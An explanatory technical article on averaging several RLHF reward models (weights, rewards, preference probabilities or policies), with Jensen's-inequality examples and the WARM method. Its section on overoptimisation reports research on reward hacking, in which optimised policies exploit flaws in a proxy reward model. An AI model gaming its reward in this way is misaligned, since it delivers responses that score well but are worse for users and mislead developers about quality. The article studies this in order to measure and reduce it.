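# Combining several reward models: averaging weights, rewards, preferences or policies

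## Reward models and the four points at which several can be averaged

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use that number to train or filter a language model when asking a person about every response would take too long. The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and was used to train ChatGPT.

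Developers often have several reward models for one job. They may have trained the same architecture five times with different random seeds, or trained one model for helpfulness and another for factual accuracy, but the training run needs a single signal. They can average at least four things: the networks' weights, their scores, the preference probabilities that the scores imply, or the language models that training on each score would produce. These quantities are related nonlinearly, so averaging each one generally gives a different result.

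### From comparisons to a score

The training data consist of comparisons. A person sees a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one, which leaves a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual assumption is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the modern form in a few lines. Every item i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and a judge picks i over j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as exp(r_i) lets the score r_i be any real number, and dividing through by exp(r_i) gives

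P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside it is called the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change any prediction. That constant is therefore arbitrary, which causes problems when raw scores from different models are averaged.

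Developers usually build the network from an existing language model by adding a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. They then adjust the weights to minimise the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

averaged over the dataset. A pair with margin 0 costs log 2, about 0.69. A margin of 4 in the right direction costs about 0.02, and the same margin in the wrong direction costs about 4.02, so confident mistakes dominate the training. Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the average over the data: maximising the average probability of the observed choices is a different objective from maximising their average log-probability. The same issue, on which side of a nonlinear function the average sits, returns at every later step.

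The resulting models are useful but far from perfect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 3 billion parameters that picked the human-preferred response in 71% of held-out comparisons of summaries and 69% of comparisons of assistant dialogue. People do not agree with one another much more often than that. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) cite 72.6% agreement between the labellers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, though that figure comes from different data.

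### Choosing responses and training policies

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which needs no further training. It samples n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

The alternative is to change the language model itself by reinforcement learning. Here it helps to think of the language model as a policy, π(y|x), a probability distribution over responses y to the prompt x. The model before reward optimisation is the reference policy, π_ref. Training maximises

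E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's responses, and it measures how far the policy has moved. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

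This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective turns the objective into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best choice is π = π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the result from much the same ingredients and traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and through control theory. The literature on tuning language models, he observes, largely rediscovered it.

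The parameter β acts as a temperature. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the better one 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1, and 1.1 times as often at β = 10. A large β therefore keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy, while a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response. (Some papers use β for the inverse, which reverses its effect.) Training only approximates the optimum, so the closed form is an idealisation, but it allows exact statements about averaging policies.

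Best-of-n also moves the distribution of responses away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can therefore be compared by KL, but the comparison is not very fair. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods.

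### Overoptimisation and the control reward

Any search for high-scoring responses also finds ones that the reward model scores too highly. The search improves the responses up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Observing this requires a second measure of quality, and human ratings are expensive in the quantities needed. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and measured the gold score. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Under reinforcement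 learning, the gold score followed d(a − b·log d). They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results at n = 60,000. In their set-up, the KL penalty did little more than stop the run earlier. It gave no better gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also offer a toy model of the simplest way this can go wrong. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A response that scores one unit above average on the proxy then has a true reward only Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) units above average, on average. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality never falls in this toy case, however hard one optimises, so the falls they measured must have another cause,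 such as noise with a different distribution or errors that the search selects for.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score achievable with each proxy grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits about equally well. On either curve, each additional comparison of the same kind raises the best gold score by less.

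Ramé and colleagues judge their results with a control reward, which comes from a separate model that is not used for optimisation. In their reinforcement learning runs, the control reward rises at first and later falls, the usual sign of overoptimisation. A control reward can also be wrong, and it can be wrong in the same places as the model under test. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as their control, but they had trained it on the same preference data as the smaller ones. They therefore added a second check, using a large language model that was not trained on those data. They prompted it to compare responses in both orders, eight times per order, and took the majority verdict.

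### The chain from weights to policy

Everything above fits into one chain. The weights φ of a reward model determine its score r(x, y) for each response. Two scores give a margin, and the sigmoid turns the margin into a preference probability. The scores also determine a policy, through the exponential and the normalising constant Z(x). Strictly, the chain forks after the scores, since the optimal policy follows from the rewards and not from the pairwise probabilities, but both branches depend on the rewards only through margins. For two responses to the same prompt,

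log[π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)] = log[π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + margin/β,

because Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues run this relation backwards: given a policy and its reference, they recover the reward that the policy implicitly maximises, up to a constant for each prompt.

M reward models can be averaged at any step in the chain. The formulas use equal weights for brevity, and Δ_i is the margin of model i.

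| Quantity | Average over M models | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights φ_i | one network with weights (1/M) Σ φ_i | Weight averaging |
| Scores r_i(x, y) | (1/M) Σ r_i(x, y) | Reward averaging |
| Preference probabilities σ(Δ_i) | (1/M) Σ σ(Δ_i) | Probability averaging |
| Policies π_i | (1/M) Σ π_i | Arithmetic mixture |
| Policies π_i | product of π_i^(1/M), renormalised | Geometric mixture |

The policies take two rows because there are two common ways to average probability distributions. The arithmetic mixture picks one of the M policies at random for each response. The geometric mixture averages log-probabilities, so a response that any one policy almost never produces becomes rare in the result.

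Moving the average from one row to the next can change the outcome, because none of the functions linking the rows is a straight line. A network's output is not linear in its weights, the sigmoid flattens at both ends, and the exponential magnifies large scores. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of some of the resulting differences. When weights are averaged, there is no general guarantee that the resulting network even works. Ramé and colleagues rely on the reward models having started from the same pretrained model, and they note that the property they need fails for networks trained from scratch.

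### What "logit" means in each setting

The word "logit" is used in two senses, which causes much confusion about these averages. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the inverse of the sigmoid. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the logit of the preference probability is therefore the margin. Practitioners also use "logit" to mean the reward of a single response. Lambert describes the reward head as producing "a single logit", and Ramé and colleagues describe ordinary ensembles as averaging "the logits" of several reward models. The average of several margins equals the margin between the averaged rewards, so for these models averaging logits in either sense is equivalent to averaging rewards.

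For a language model that judges in words, the logit describes a different event from a preference between two responses. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that reads one response and one criterion, then answers Yes or No. Its score is σ(log P(Yes) − log P(No)), where the difference is the logit of the event that the response meets the criterion. The judge does not compare responses, so a high value does not imply that people would prefer this response to another.

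Other judges give a grade, say from 1 to 5, and their token probabilities form a distribution over the grades. The score can be the most likely grade or the expected grade, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports cases in which the expected grade represents the judgment better. With several judges, the order of operations matters again. Suppose one judge puts 90% on grade 5 and 10% on grade 1, while another splits evenly between them. Their expected grades are 4.6 and 3.0, with a mean of 3.8. Averaging their log-probabilities and renormalising gives 75% on grade 5 and 25% on grade 1, for an expected grade of 4.0. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) combine judges in this second way, with weights that depend on the example. They warn that a single judge with near-zero probability on the correct grade can sharply lower the pool's probability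 for that grade. The training method in *Judging the Judges* (2026) also starts from token log-probabilities, but it averages expected grades, weighted by each judge's confidence, rather than the judges' logits.

Finally, policies can be averaged through their logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. Averaging the logits across policies and renormalising gives a geometric mixture at each token, which may not equal the geometric mixture over whole responses.

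### Noisy copies and different targets

The right average depends on why there are several reward models. One reason is that each is an imperfect estimate of the same thing. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. Their accuracies on held-out preference data were nearly identical, with standard deviations below one percentage point on the two preference tasks. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different responses highest more than half of the time. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same preference labels also disagreed by more than a constant shift. *RewardUQ* (2026) treats this spread as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having a finite number of comparisons.

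Averaging makes statistical sense for copies of this sort. In the toy model of Gao and colleagues, with equal variances, half of an apparent gain was real. Averaging four models with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the real share to 80%, but independence is a generous assumption for models that share their training data. In the setting of Aouad and colleagues, where the M comparisons are the only source of information about quality, an ensemble can approach their upper bound but cannot raise it. They prove the bound for any policy that uses the comparisons, whatever reward model is fitted to them.

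The other reason to combine reward models is that they represent different objectives or different people. In that case, there is no shared true score for the average to approach. Averaging a helpfulness score with a factuality score sets how much of a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each score is measured in log-odds of a rater's choice, so its scale reflects how consistently raters chose, not how much the quality matters.

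If seven of ten noisy copies of a reward model favour a response, that is evidence that the response is better, and more data should make the other three favour it too. When the ten models instead represent ten people, that 70% share is itself the result. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds ensembles to represent people, so that the share of members preferring a response matches the share of people who do. If that share of people is p, the share among k randomly drawn annotators has variance p(1 − p)/k, so giving each of them a reward model achieves an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, the typical error is ten percentage points or less.

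A single reward model trained on everyone's choices already aggregates them, even if its developers didn't intend it to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, in an idealised setting, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the number of rivals each voter ranks below it, summed over voters. The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose three people rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B has seven Borda points to A's six, so the fitted reward model ranks B first.

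Retraining on the same pooled data with new seeds produces noisy copies of that compromise. If every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these five rankings gives A a probability of about 0.42 of being preferred to B, although three of the five people prefer A. Averaging the copies reduces the scatter around 0.42 but does not recover the true share of 0.6.

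## Why the averages differ: Jensen's inequality and a worked example

Suppose three reward models compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. The first scores A 5 points above B, and the other two score A 2 points below B. The mean margin is +0.33, which the sigmoid converts to a 58% chance that people prefer A. Applying the sigmoid to each margin first gives chances of 99.3%, 11.9% and 11.9%, and their mean is 41%. Averaging the rewards therefore favors A, while averaging the probabilities favors B.

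The two calculations differ only in whether they apply the sigmoid before or after averaging. The order would not matter if the sigmoid were a straight line.

### Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with x² or e^x. It is concave if that line never rises above the graph. In 1906 the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published the inequality that now has his name: if f is convex, then

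E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]),

where E is the average over the possible values of X. For a concave function the inequality points the other way. The proof takes one step. A convex curve never goes below its tangent at the mean m, so f(x) ≥ f(m) + f′(m)(x − m) for every x. Averaging both sides removes the last term, because deviations from the mean average to zero.

The difference E[f(X)] − f(E[X]) is the Jensen gap. To estimate its size, add one more term to the tangent:

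f(x) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)(x − m) + ½ f″(m)(x − m)².

Averaging again gives

gap ≈ ½ f″(m) · Var(X),

or half the second derivative times the variance. The gap therefore needs both a bend in the function and some spread in the inputs. Mishra (2026), in *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian*, gives two guarantees to go with this estimate. If the second derivative always lies between two values, the gap lies between half of each value times the variance. And the estimate is off by at most one sixth of the largest third derivative (ignoring sign), times the mean cubed size of the deviations.

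For an ensemble, X is the margin of a member picked at random, so the variance is the mean squared deviation over the members.

### The sigmoid bends both ways

The second derivative of the sigmoid, which Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, uses for the same estimate, is

σ″(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))(1 − 2σ(Δ)).

The last factor determines the sign of the second derivative. It is positive when the preference probability is below one half and negative when it is above, so the sigmoid is convex for negative margins and concave for positive ones. If every model prefers A, Jensen's inequality guarantees that averaging probabilities gives A a probability no higher than averaging rewards does. If every model prefers B, A's probability is no lower. In both cases, if the two methods differ, averaging probabilities gives the result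 closer to one half.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives a practical example of this pull. A forecasting system runs five times on one question, and a run that crashes returns 50% by default. If four runs give 95% and one crashes, the mean probability is 86%, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 91%. Five reward models would produce the same two averages if four gave a margin of 2.94 and one gave a margin of 0.

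The gap is small when the margins vary little. The sigmoid's second derivative never exceeds 0.096 in absolute value, so by Mishra's first guarantee the gap is at most 0.048 times the variance of the margins. The limit is 1.2 percentage points for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 4.8 for a standard deviation of 1.

In the example the standard deviation is 3.3 and the variance is 10.9. At the mean margin of 0.33 the second derivative is −0.040, so the estimated gap is −22 points, which would put A at 36%. The true figure is 41%. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, but this is mostly luck. Mishra's bound on its error is 0.88 here, which excludes almost no possible values for a probability. Adding the next term of the expansion, which accounts for skewness, gives −11%, and adding the one after that gives 46%. More terms won't help, because the sigmoid's series around 0.33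 converges only for margins within about 3.2 of that point, and the first model's margin is 4.7 away. Daunizeau found a related failure in which the second-order formula stops being an S-shaped function of the mean as the variance grows.

### Why the winner flips

A pull towards 50% could lower A from 58% to 51%, but not to 41%, so something else must move the average below 50%.

To separate the two effects, it helps to know what would happen if the margins had the same mean and variance but followed a normal distribution. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, derives the answer by replacing the sigmoid with a similar curve, Φ(λΔ), where Φ(z) is the probability that standard normal noise falls below z. Matching the slopes at zero gives λ² = π/8. If the margin Δ is itself normal, with mean m and variance v, then λΔ minus the noise is also normal, with mean λm and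 variance 1 + λ²v. The probability that this difference is positive is Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)). Converting back to a sigmoid gives the form in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025):

E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

The spread of the members acts like extra noise in the judgment, shrinking the margin without changing its sign. Daunizeau replaces π/8, about 0.393, with a fitted constant of 0.368 and reports a relative error below 2% across a wide range of means and variances.

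With m = 0.33 and v = 10.9, the formula gives 54%, so spread alone would lower A's probability by about four points. The other 13 points come from the lopsidedness of the margins, since one model gives A a large positive margin and two give it moderate negative ones. The sigmoid is nearly flat above a margin of 5, so the first model's large margin counts for much less after the conversion than before it.

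A flip can occur only when the margins are asymmetric about their mean. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that for two equally weighted probabilities, the plain mean and the log-odds mean always fall on the same side of one half. For margins a and b, the mean probability exceeds one half when σ(a) > 1 − σ(b) = σ(−b). This holds exactly when a + b > 0, which is also when the mean margin is positive. Two equally weighted reward models therefore can't produce a flip between two responses. The same argument covers any ensemble whose margins are symmetric about their mean, because each member can be paired with its mirror image, and each pair favors the same response as the overall mean margin.

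Skew can also work in the opposite direction. Margins of −5, 3 and 3 have the same mean of 0.33, so reward averaging again gives A 58%. Probability averaging gives 64%, which is further from one half, while the second-order estimate, which ignores skew, predicts 30%. Probability averaging therefore reliably pulls the result towards one half when the members agree on the winner or their margins are roughly symmetric, but it may not in a small ensemble with an outlier.

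With more than two responses, two models are enough for the arithmetic and geometric means to rank different responses first. Suppose one model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, and the other gives them 2%, 30% and 68%. The arithmetic mean puts A first with 36%. The geometric mean puts B first by a wide margin, because A and C each get only 2% from one of the models. *Ensembles of Vision Transformers as a New Paradigm for Automated Classification* (2022) describes this property of the geometric mean as a veto.

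### Whether 58% or 41% is right

The right way to combine the three models depends on what they represent. Tammet and colleagues match combination rules to the situations that make them exact. The plain mean of the probabilities is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. If one of the three models describes the person who will judge the responses, and each is equally likely to be that model, then that person prefers A with probability 41%. If the models instead report independent evidence about a single fact, and all start from even odds, the right rule is to add their log-odds. The margins here sum to +1, which gives a probability of 73%. Reward averaging divides that sum by three, which is exact if, for example, each model overstates its log-odds threefold. Reward models that share their training comparisons don't fit either case neatly, because they estimate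 the same quantity but are far from independent.

The training loss gives another way to compare the two averages, since it is convex both in the probability of the chosen response and in the margin. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which trains a reward model to produce a distribution of rewards instead of a single score, uses the first of these facts: the loss of the mean probability can't exceed the mean of the individual losses. The second fact says the same for the mean margin. In the example the losses are:

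| | Mean loss of the three models | Loss of probability averaging | Loss of reward averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person chooses A | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| The person chooses B | 1.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

Whatever the person chooses, both averages have a lower loss than the mean loss of the three models. But if the person chooses B, the two models that prefer B each have a loss of 0.13, which is lower than that of either average. Jensen's inequality doesn't determine which average has the lower loss. In this example, reward averaging has the lower expected loss only if at least about half of people choose A.

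Experiments outside reward modelling also don't show that one kind of average is better in general. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), ensembles of separate audio and video classifiers were more accurate with averaged logits than with averaged probabilities at every ensemble size from two to eight on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotional speech. Calibrating each type of model before averaging reduced the difference, which suggests that mismatched confidence caused some of it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* prefers log-odds averaging on one forecasting benchmark but describes that choice as empirical, since Jensen's inequality does not imply it.

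### Adding the weights

So far the example gives only the three models' scores. Averaging their weights also requires specifying how the networks compute those scores, and different specifications lead to different averages.

Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer network in their work on weight-averaged reward models. The first layer has a detector for each feature of a response, set to 1 if the network learned the feature and 0 if it did not. The second layer has a readout weight for each feature, which is also 0 if the network did not learn the feature. A feature's contribution to the score is the product of its detector and its readout weight.

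The example fits this form if the features can have negative values. Suppose response A contains two features and response B contains neither. Only the first model learned the feature worth +7, but all three learned the one worth −2. A then scores 7 − 2 = 5 from the first model and −2 from each of the other two, as before.

Averaging the weights divides those for the first model's +7 feature by three in both layers, leaving a detector of 1/3 and a readout weight of 7/3. Their product is 7/9, whereas reward averaging would give 7/3. The feature that all three models share keeps its value of −2. The merged network therefore scores A at 7/9 − 2 = −1.22, a preference probability of 23%. Ramé and colleagues argue more generally that weight averaging reduces the influence of features that few training runs learn.

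This gap has the same source as the others, but here the nonlinear function is a product, so the second-order formula is exact. The mean of a product minus the product of the means is the covariance. For the detector and the readout weight of the +7 feature, the covariance is 7/3 − 7/9 = 14/9, which is the whole difference between +0.33 and −1.22. A product is neither convex nor concave, so Jensen's inequality doesn't determine the sign of the gap in general.

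The models' outputs are enough to compute the reward average and the probability average, but not the weight average. Suppose the second and third models also had a readout weight of 7 for the rare feature and lacked only the detector. They would give the same scores as before, but the merged network would have a detector of 1/3 and a readout weight of 7, and it would score A at +0.33.

### Adding the policies

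Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often. The optimal policy for a single reward model then produces A with probability σ(Δ/β), where Δ is that model's margin and β is the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 1, this is the model's preference probability for A. The policy trained on the mean reward then produces A 58% of the time, and the arithmetic mixture of the three separate policies produces it 41% of the time.

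Changing β multiplies every margin by the same factor, and so changes the spread:

| β | Policy trained on the mean reward: share of A | Arithmetic mixture of the three policies: share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 2.5 | 53% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 33% |

The two methods differ more as the penalty weakens. As β approaches zero, the policy trained on the mean reward always chooses A, however small A's lead, and each separate policy always chooses the answer its own reward model scores highest. The mixture of those policies therefore chooses A one third of the time, which is the share of reward models that score A highest. The mixture gives both answers equal probability at around β = 2.5, and the two methods most often choose different answers only when β is below that.

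The policy trained on the mean reward is the geometric mixture of the three policies, so we are comparing an average of probabilities with an average of their logarithms. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, writes the difference between the log of a mixture and the mixture of the logs as a Jensen gap for each outcome. At β = 1 this gap is 0.53 for A and 1.22 for B. Averaging the logarithms therefore cuts A's probability by a factor of 1.7, from 41% to 24%, and B's by a factor of 3.4, from 59% to 17%. Rescaling the two to sum to one gives A 58%. B loses more because the first model gives it a probability of only 0.7%.

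### When the averages agree

If every member gives the same margin, averaging rewards, probabilities or policies gives the same answer, even if the members' scores differ by a constant for each prompt. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) builds a preference model from the mean and standard deviation of an ensemble's rewards. This model reduces to the ordinary preference model as the standard deviations go to zero.

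Weight averaging depends on the members being close in their weights, and members can give identical scores without being close. For example, two networks can compute the same function but detect a feature in different hidden units. Averaging their weights halves both the detector and the readout weight for each unit, so each unit contributes a quarter of the original amount and the two together contribute half.

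When the margins differ only slightly, the two averages are usually close. If the margins in the example were a tenth as large (0.5, −0.2 and −0.2), reward averaging would give A 50.83% and probability averaging 50.76%. Halving a small spread generally cuts the gap to about a quarter. This rule is exact for a spread of any size when f = −log and the variable's logarithm is normal with variance s². *Tight Bounds on Jensen's Gap* (Mazur, Kościelniak and Struski, 2025) shows that the gap is then s²/2.

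*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a corresponding lemma for weights. The merged network's output equals the average of the members' outputs, up to an error of the order of the squared distance between the members' weights and their mean, again because the first-order terms cancel in the average. The lemma doesn't give a threshold for how close the weights must be, since that depends on how sharply the network's output curves between the members' weights. *Model soups* (2022) offers some evidence from image classifiers. For pairs of models fine-tuned with small learning rates, averaging the weights and averaging the logits gave similar accuracy, but with high learning rates averaging the logits did better. It also approximates the difference in loss between the two methods, for networks whose logits are nearly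 linear in the weights. One term of the approximation always favours averaging the logits, and it vanishes as the two models' logits become alike.

Reward and probability averaging also give the same result when the margins are symmetric about zero, however far apart they are. *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017) makes this point for the sine function, and it also holds for the sigmoid minus one half because both are odd functions. For example, two models with margins of 4 and −4 give 50% by either method, so a gap of zero is not evidence that the models agree.

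Finally, weight averaging and reward averaging coincide exactly when the members are linear heads on shared features. Suppose the developers freeze the language model and train only the last layer of each reward model. Every member then has the form r_i(x, y) = w_i · h(x, y) with the same features h, and

(1/M) Σ (w_i · h(x, y)) = ((1/M) Σ w_i) · h(x, y).

The left side is the reward average and the right side is the merged network's score. The equality holds however far apart the heads are. In the toy network, if all three models detect the rare feature and give it readout weights of 7, 0 and 0, the merged network scores A at 7/3 − 2 = +0.33. The probability average of the same three heads is still 41%, because the sigmoid comes after the last linear layer.

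## Averaging the weights of reward models

Weight averaging produces a single network that takes no more computation to run than any one of the models averaged. Averaging the rewards of ten models takes ten times as much computation for every response, and a reinforcement learning run scores a great many responses. But averaging the weights of networks with unrelated training histories usually fails.

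### Why averaging works for fine-tuned networks

Networks trained from different starting points generally detect the same features in different hidden units, so averaging their weights combines units that detect unrelated features.

In 2020, papers by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues and by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues examined the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. Some pairs turn out to be linearly mode connected, meaning that networks on the line between them are no worse than the two ends would suggest. Ramé and colleagues write this condition for two reward models with weights φ₁ and φ₂ as

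Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂) for every λ from 0 to 1,

where Acc is the share of test comparisons that a model ranks correctly. If the two models reach 74% and 76%, the midpoint has to reach at least 75%.

Averaging the weights of reward models depends on shared pretraining. According to Ramé and colleagues, shared pretraining limits how far the fine-tuning runs drift apart, so they stay within one convex region of the loss surface. Sharing only the random starting weights is not enough.

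Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. In 2022, *Model soups* instead averaged the versions' weights, and the averaged image classifier was often more accurate than the best single one. A greedy variant adds one model at a time to the average and keeps it only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall.

### The WARM procedure

In January 2024, Ramé and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to reward models under the name WARM, for weight averaged reward models. The procedure has four steps:

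1. Take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on example responses.
2. Freeze that model and train only a linear reward head on top of it. Every member starts with this same head, because a random one would distort the pretrained features early in training.
3. Fine-tune M copies of the whole network on the same preference comparisons, with small differences between the runs.
4. Average each weight over the M copies.

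The differences in the third step matter because averaging identical networks gains nothing, but networks that drift too far apart can't be averaged. In WARM, each run uses the comparisons in a different order. Each run also has one of three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001) and drops out either 5% or 10% of the units during training.

Starting the members from different checkpoints of the first step, a method called Baklava, adds further diversity. That step lasted 12,000 training steps, and members could start from the weights after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 of them. Much earlier checkpoints would have made the reward models far less accurate. Averaging two checkpoints from a single reward-model run took less compute but worked less well, since early checkpoints are inaccurate and late ones are nearly identical.

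The main WARM experiments used ten reward models, ranked by accuracy. A WARM model with M members averages the weights of the M best. Adding members from best to worst gave more accurate models than adding them from worst to best.

### When merging matches reward averaging

A Taylor expansion gives the form of the squared-distance error that separates the merged network's output from the averaged one. Let φ̄ be the average weights and d_i = φ_i − φ̄ the distance of member i from them. Expanding each member's reward around φ̄ gives

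r(φ_i) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r · d_i + ½ d_iᵀ H d_i,

where ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives, both at φ̄. Averaging over the members cancels the gradient term, which leaves

reward average − merged reward ≈ average of ½ d_iᵀ H d_i.

For two models mixed in proportions 1 − λ and λ, the right-hand side becomes ½ λ(1 − λ) dᵀ H d, with d = φ₁ − φ₂. The gap is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and largest at λ = ½. It also depends on the direction of d, and can be small even when the models are far apart if the reward hardly curves in that direction.

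Ramé and colleagues tested the approximation on pairs of reward models, comparing the accuracy of the merged network with that of the averaged rewards for values of λ from 0 to 1. On comparisons of summaries from language models not represented in the training data, the two curves nearly coincided. Both were above the straight line between the individual models' accuracies, and the gain was larger for more diverse pairs of models. However, the effects are small, since the plotted accuracies were all between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%.

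Equal accuracy also doesn't imply equal rewards. Halving every margin leaves a reward model's accuracy unchanged, but it has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the KL penalty coefficient β.

### Why rarely learned features fade

Ramé and colleagues found that merging weights often did slightly better than averaging rewards on unfamiliar data. This suggests that merging is more than a way to approximate reward averaging with less computation, since an approximation would be expected to do slightly worse. They explain the result with the two-layer network from the worked example above.

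In their general version, the label y is +1 or −1, and feature j is a vector z_j, which appears in the input as y·z_j plus a little noise. Each training run learns feature j with probability p_j. The detector f_j is 1 if the run learns the feature and 0 otherwise. The best readout for a given set of detectors is the sum of f_j·z_j, so when the features are orthogonal, feature j contributes y·f_j²·|z_j|² to the reward.

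Reward averaging takes the mean of f_j² over the runs. Since f_j is 0 or 1, f_j² equals f_j, and with many runs the mean approaches p_j. Weight averaging takes the mean of f_j in each layer and multiplies the two means, so the product approaches p_j². With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore has a coefficient of 0.81 instead of 0.9, and one that 10% of runs learn has 0.01 instead of 0.1.

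These are limits for infinitely many members. With M members the expected coefficient under weight averaging is

p² + p(1 − p)/M,

because the square of an average exceeds the square of its expected value by the average's variance. For p = 0.1 this gives 0.055 with two members, 0.025 with six and 0.019 with ten. Merging two models therefore roughly halves the influence of a rare feature, compared with reward averaging. A much stronger effect takes many members.

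This would help against wrong labels. A network can fit a mislabelled comparison only by relying on some accidental detail of the text, and that detail is likely to differ between runs. Genuine signs of quality recur across the dataset, so most runs should learn them.

The derivation rests on strong assumptions, and relaxing them can change the result. The first is that features are orthogonal. Suppose instead that two features point in the same direction, perhaps because they are two cues for the same mistake, and that half of the runs learn one cue while the other half learn the other. Each cue has p = ½, so the formula predicts that merging will halve their combined effect. But merging preserves all of it, because the readout from one run also works with the detector from another. Weight averaging therefore doesn't suppress every feature that few runs have learned, only those that few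 runs have learned in any form.

The assumption that detectors are all-or-nothing is harder to defend. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network that already represents most features, so the runs may differ mainly in how strongly they use each one. Suppose that for some feature, the detector and readout are both 1.1 in half the runs and both 0.9 in the other half. Averaging the rewards gives the feature a coefficient of 1.01, and averaging the weights gives 1.00. The large effect appears only if some runs ignore a feature entirely.

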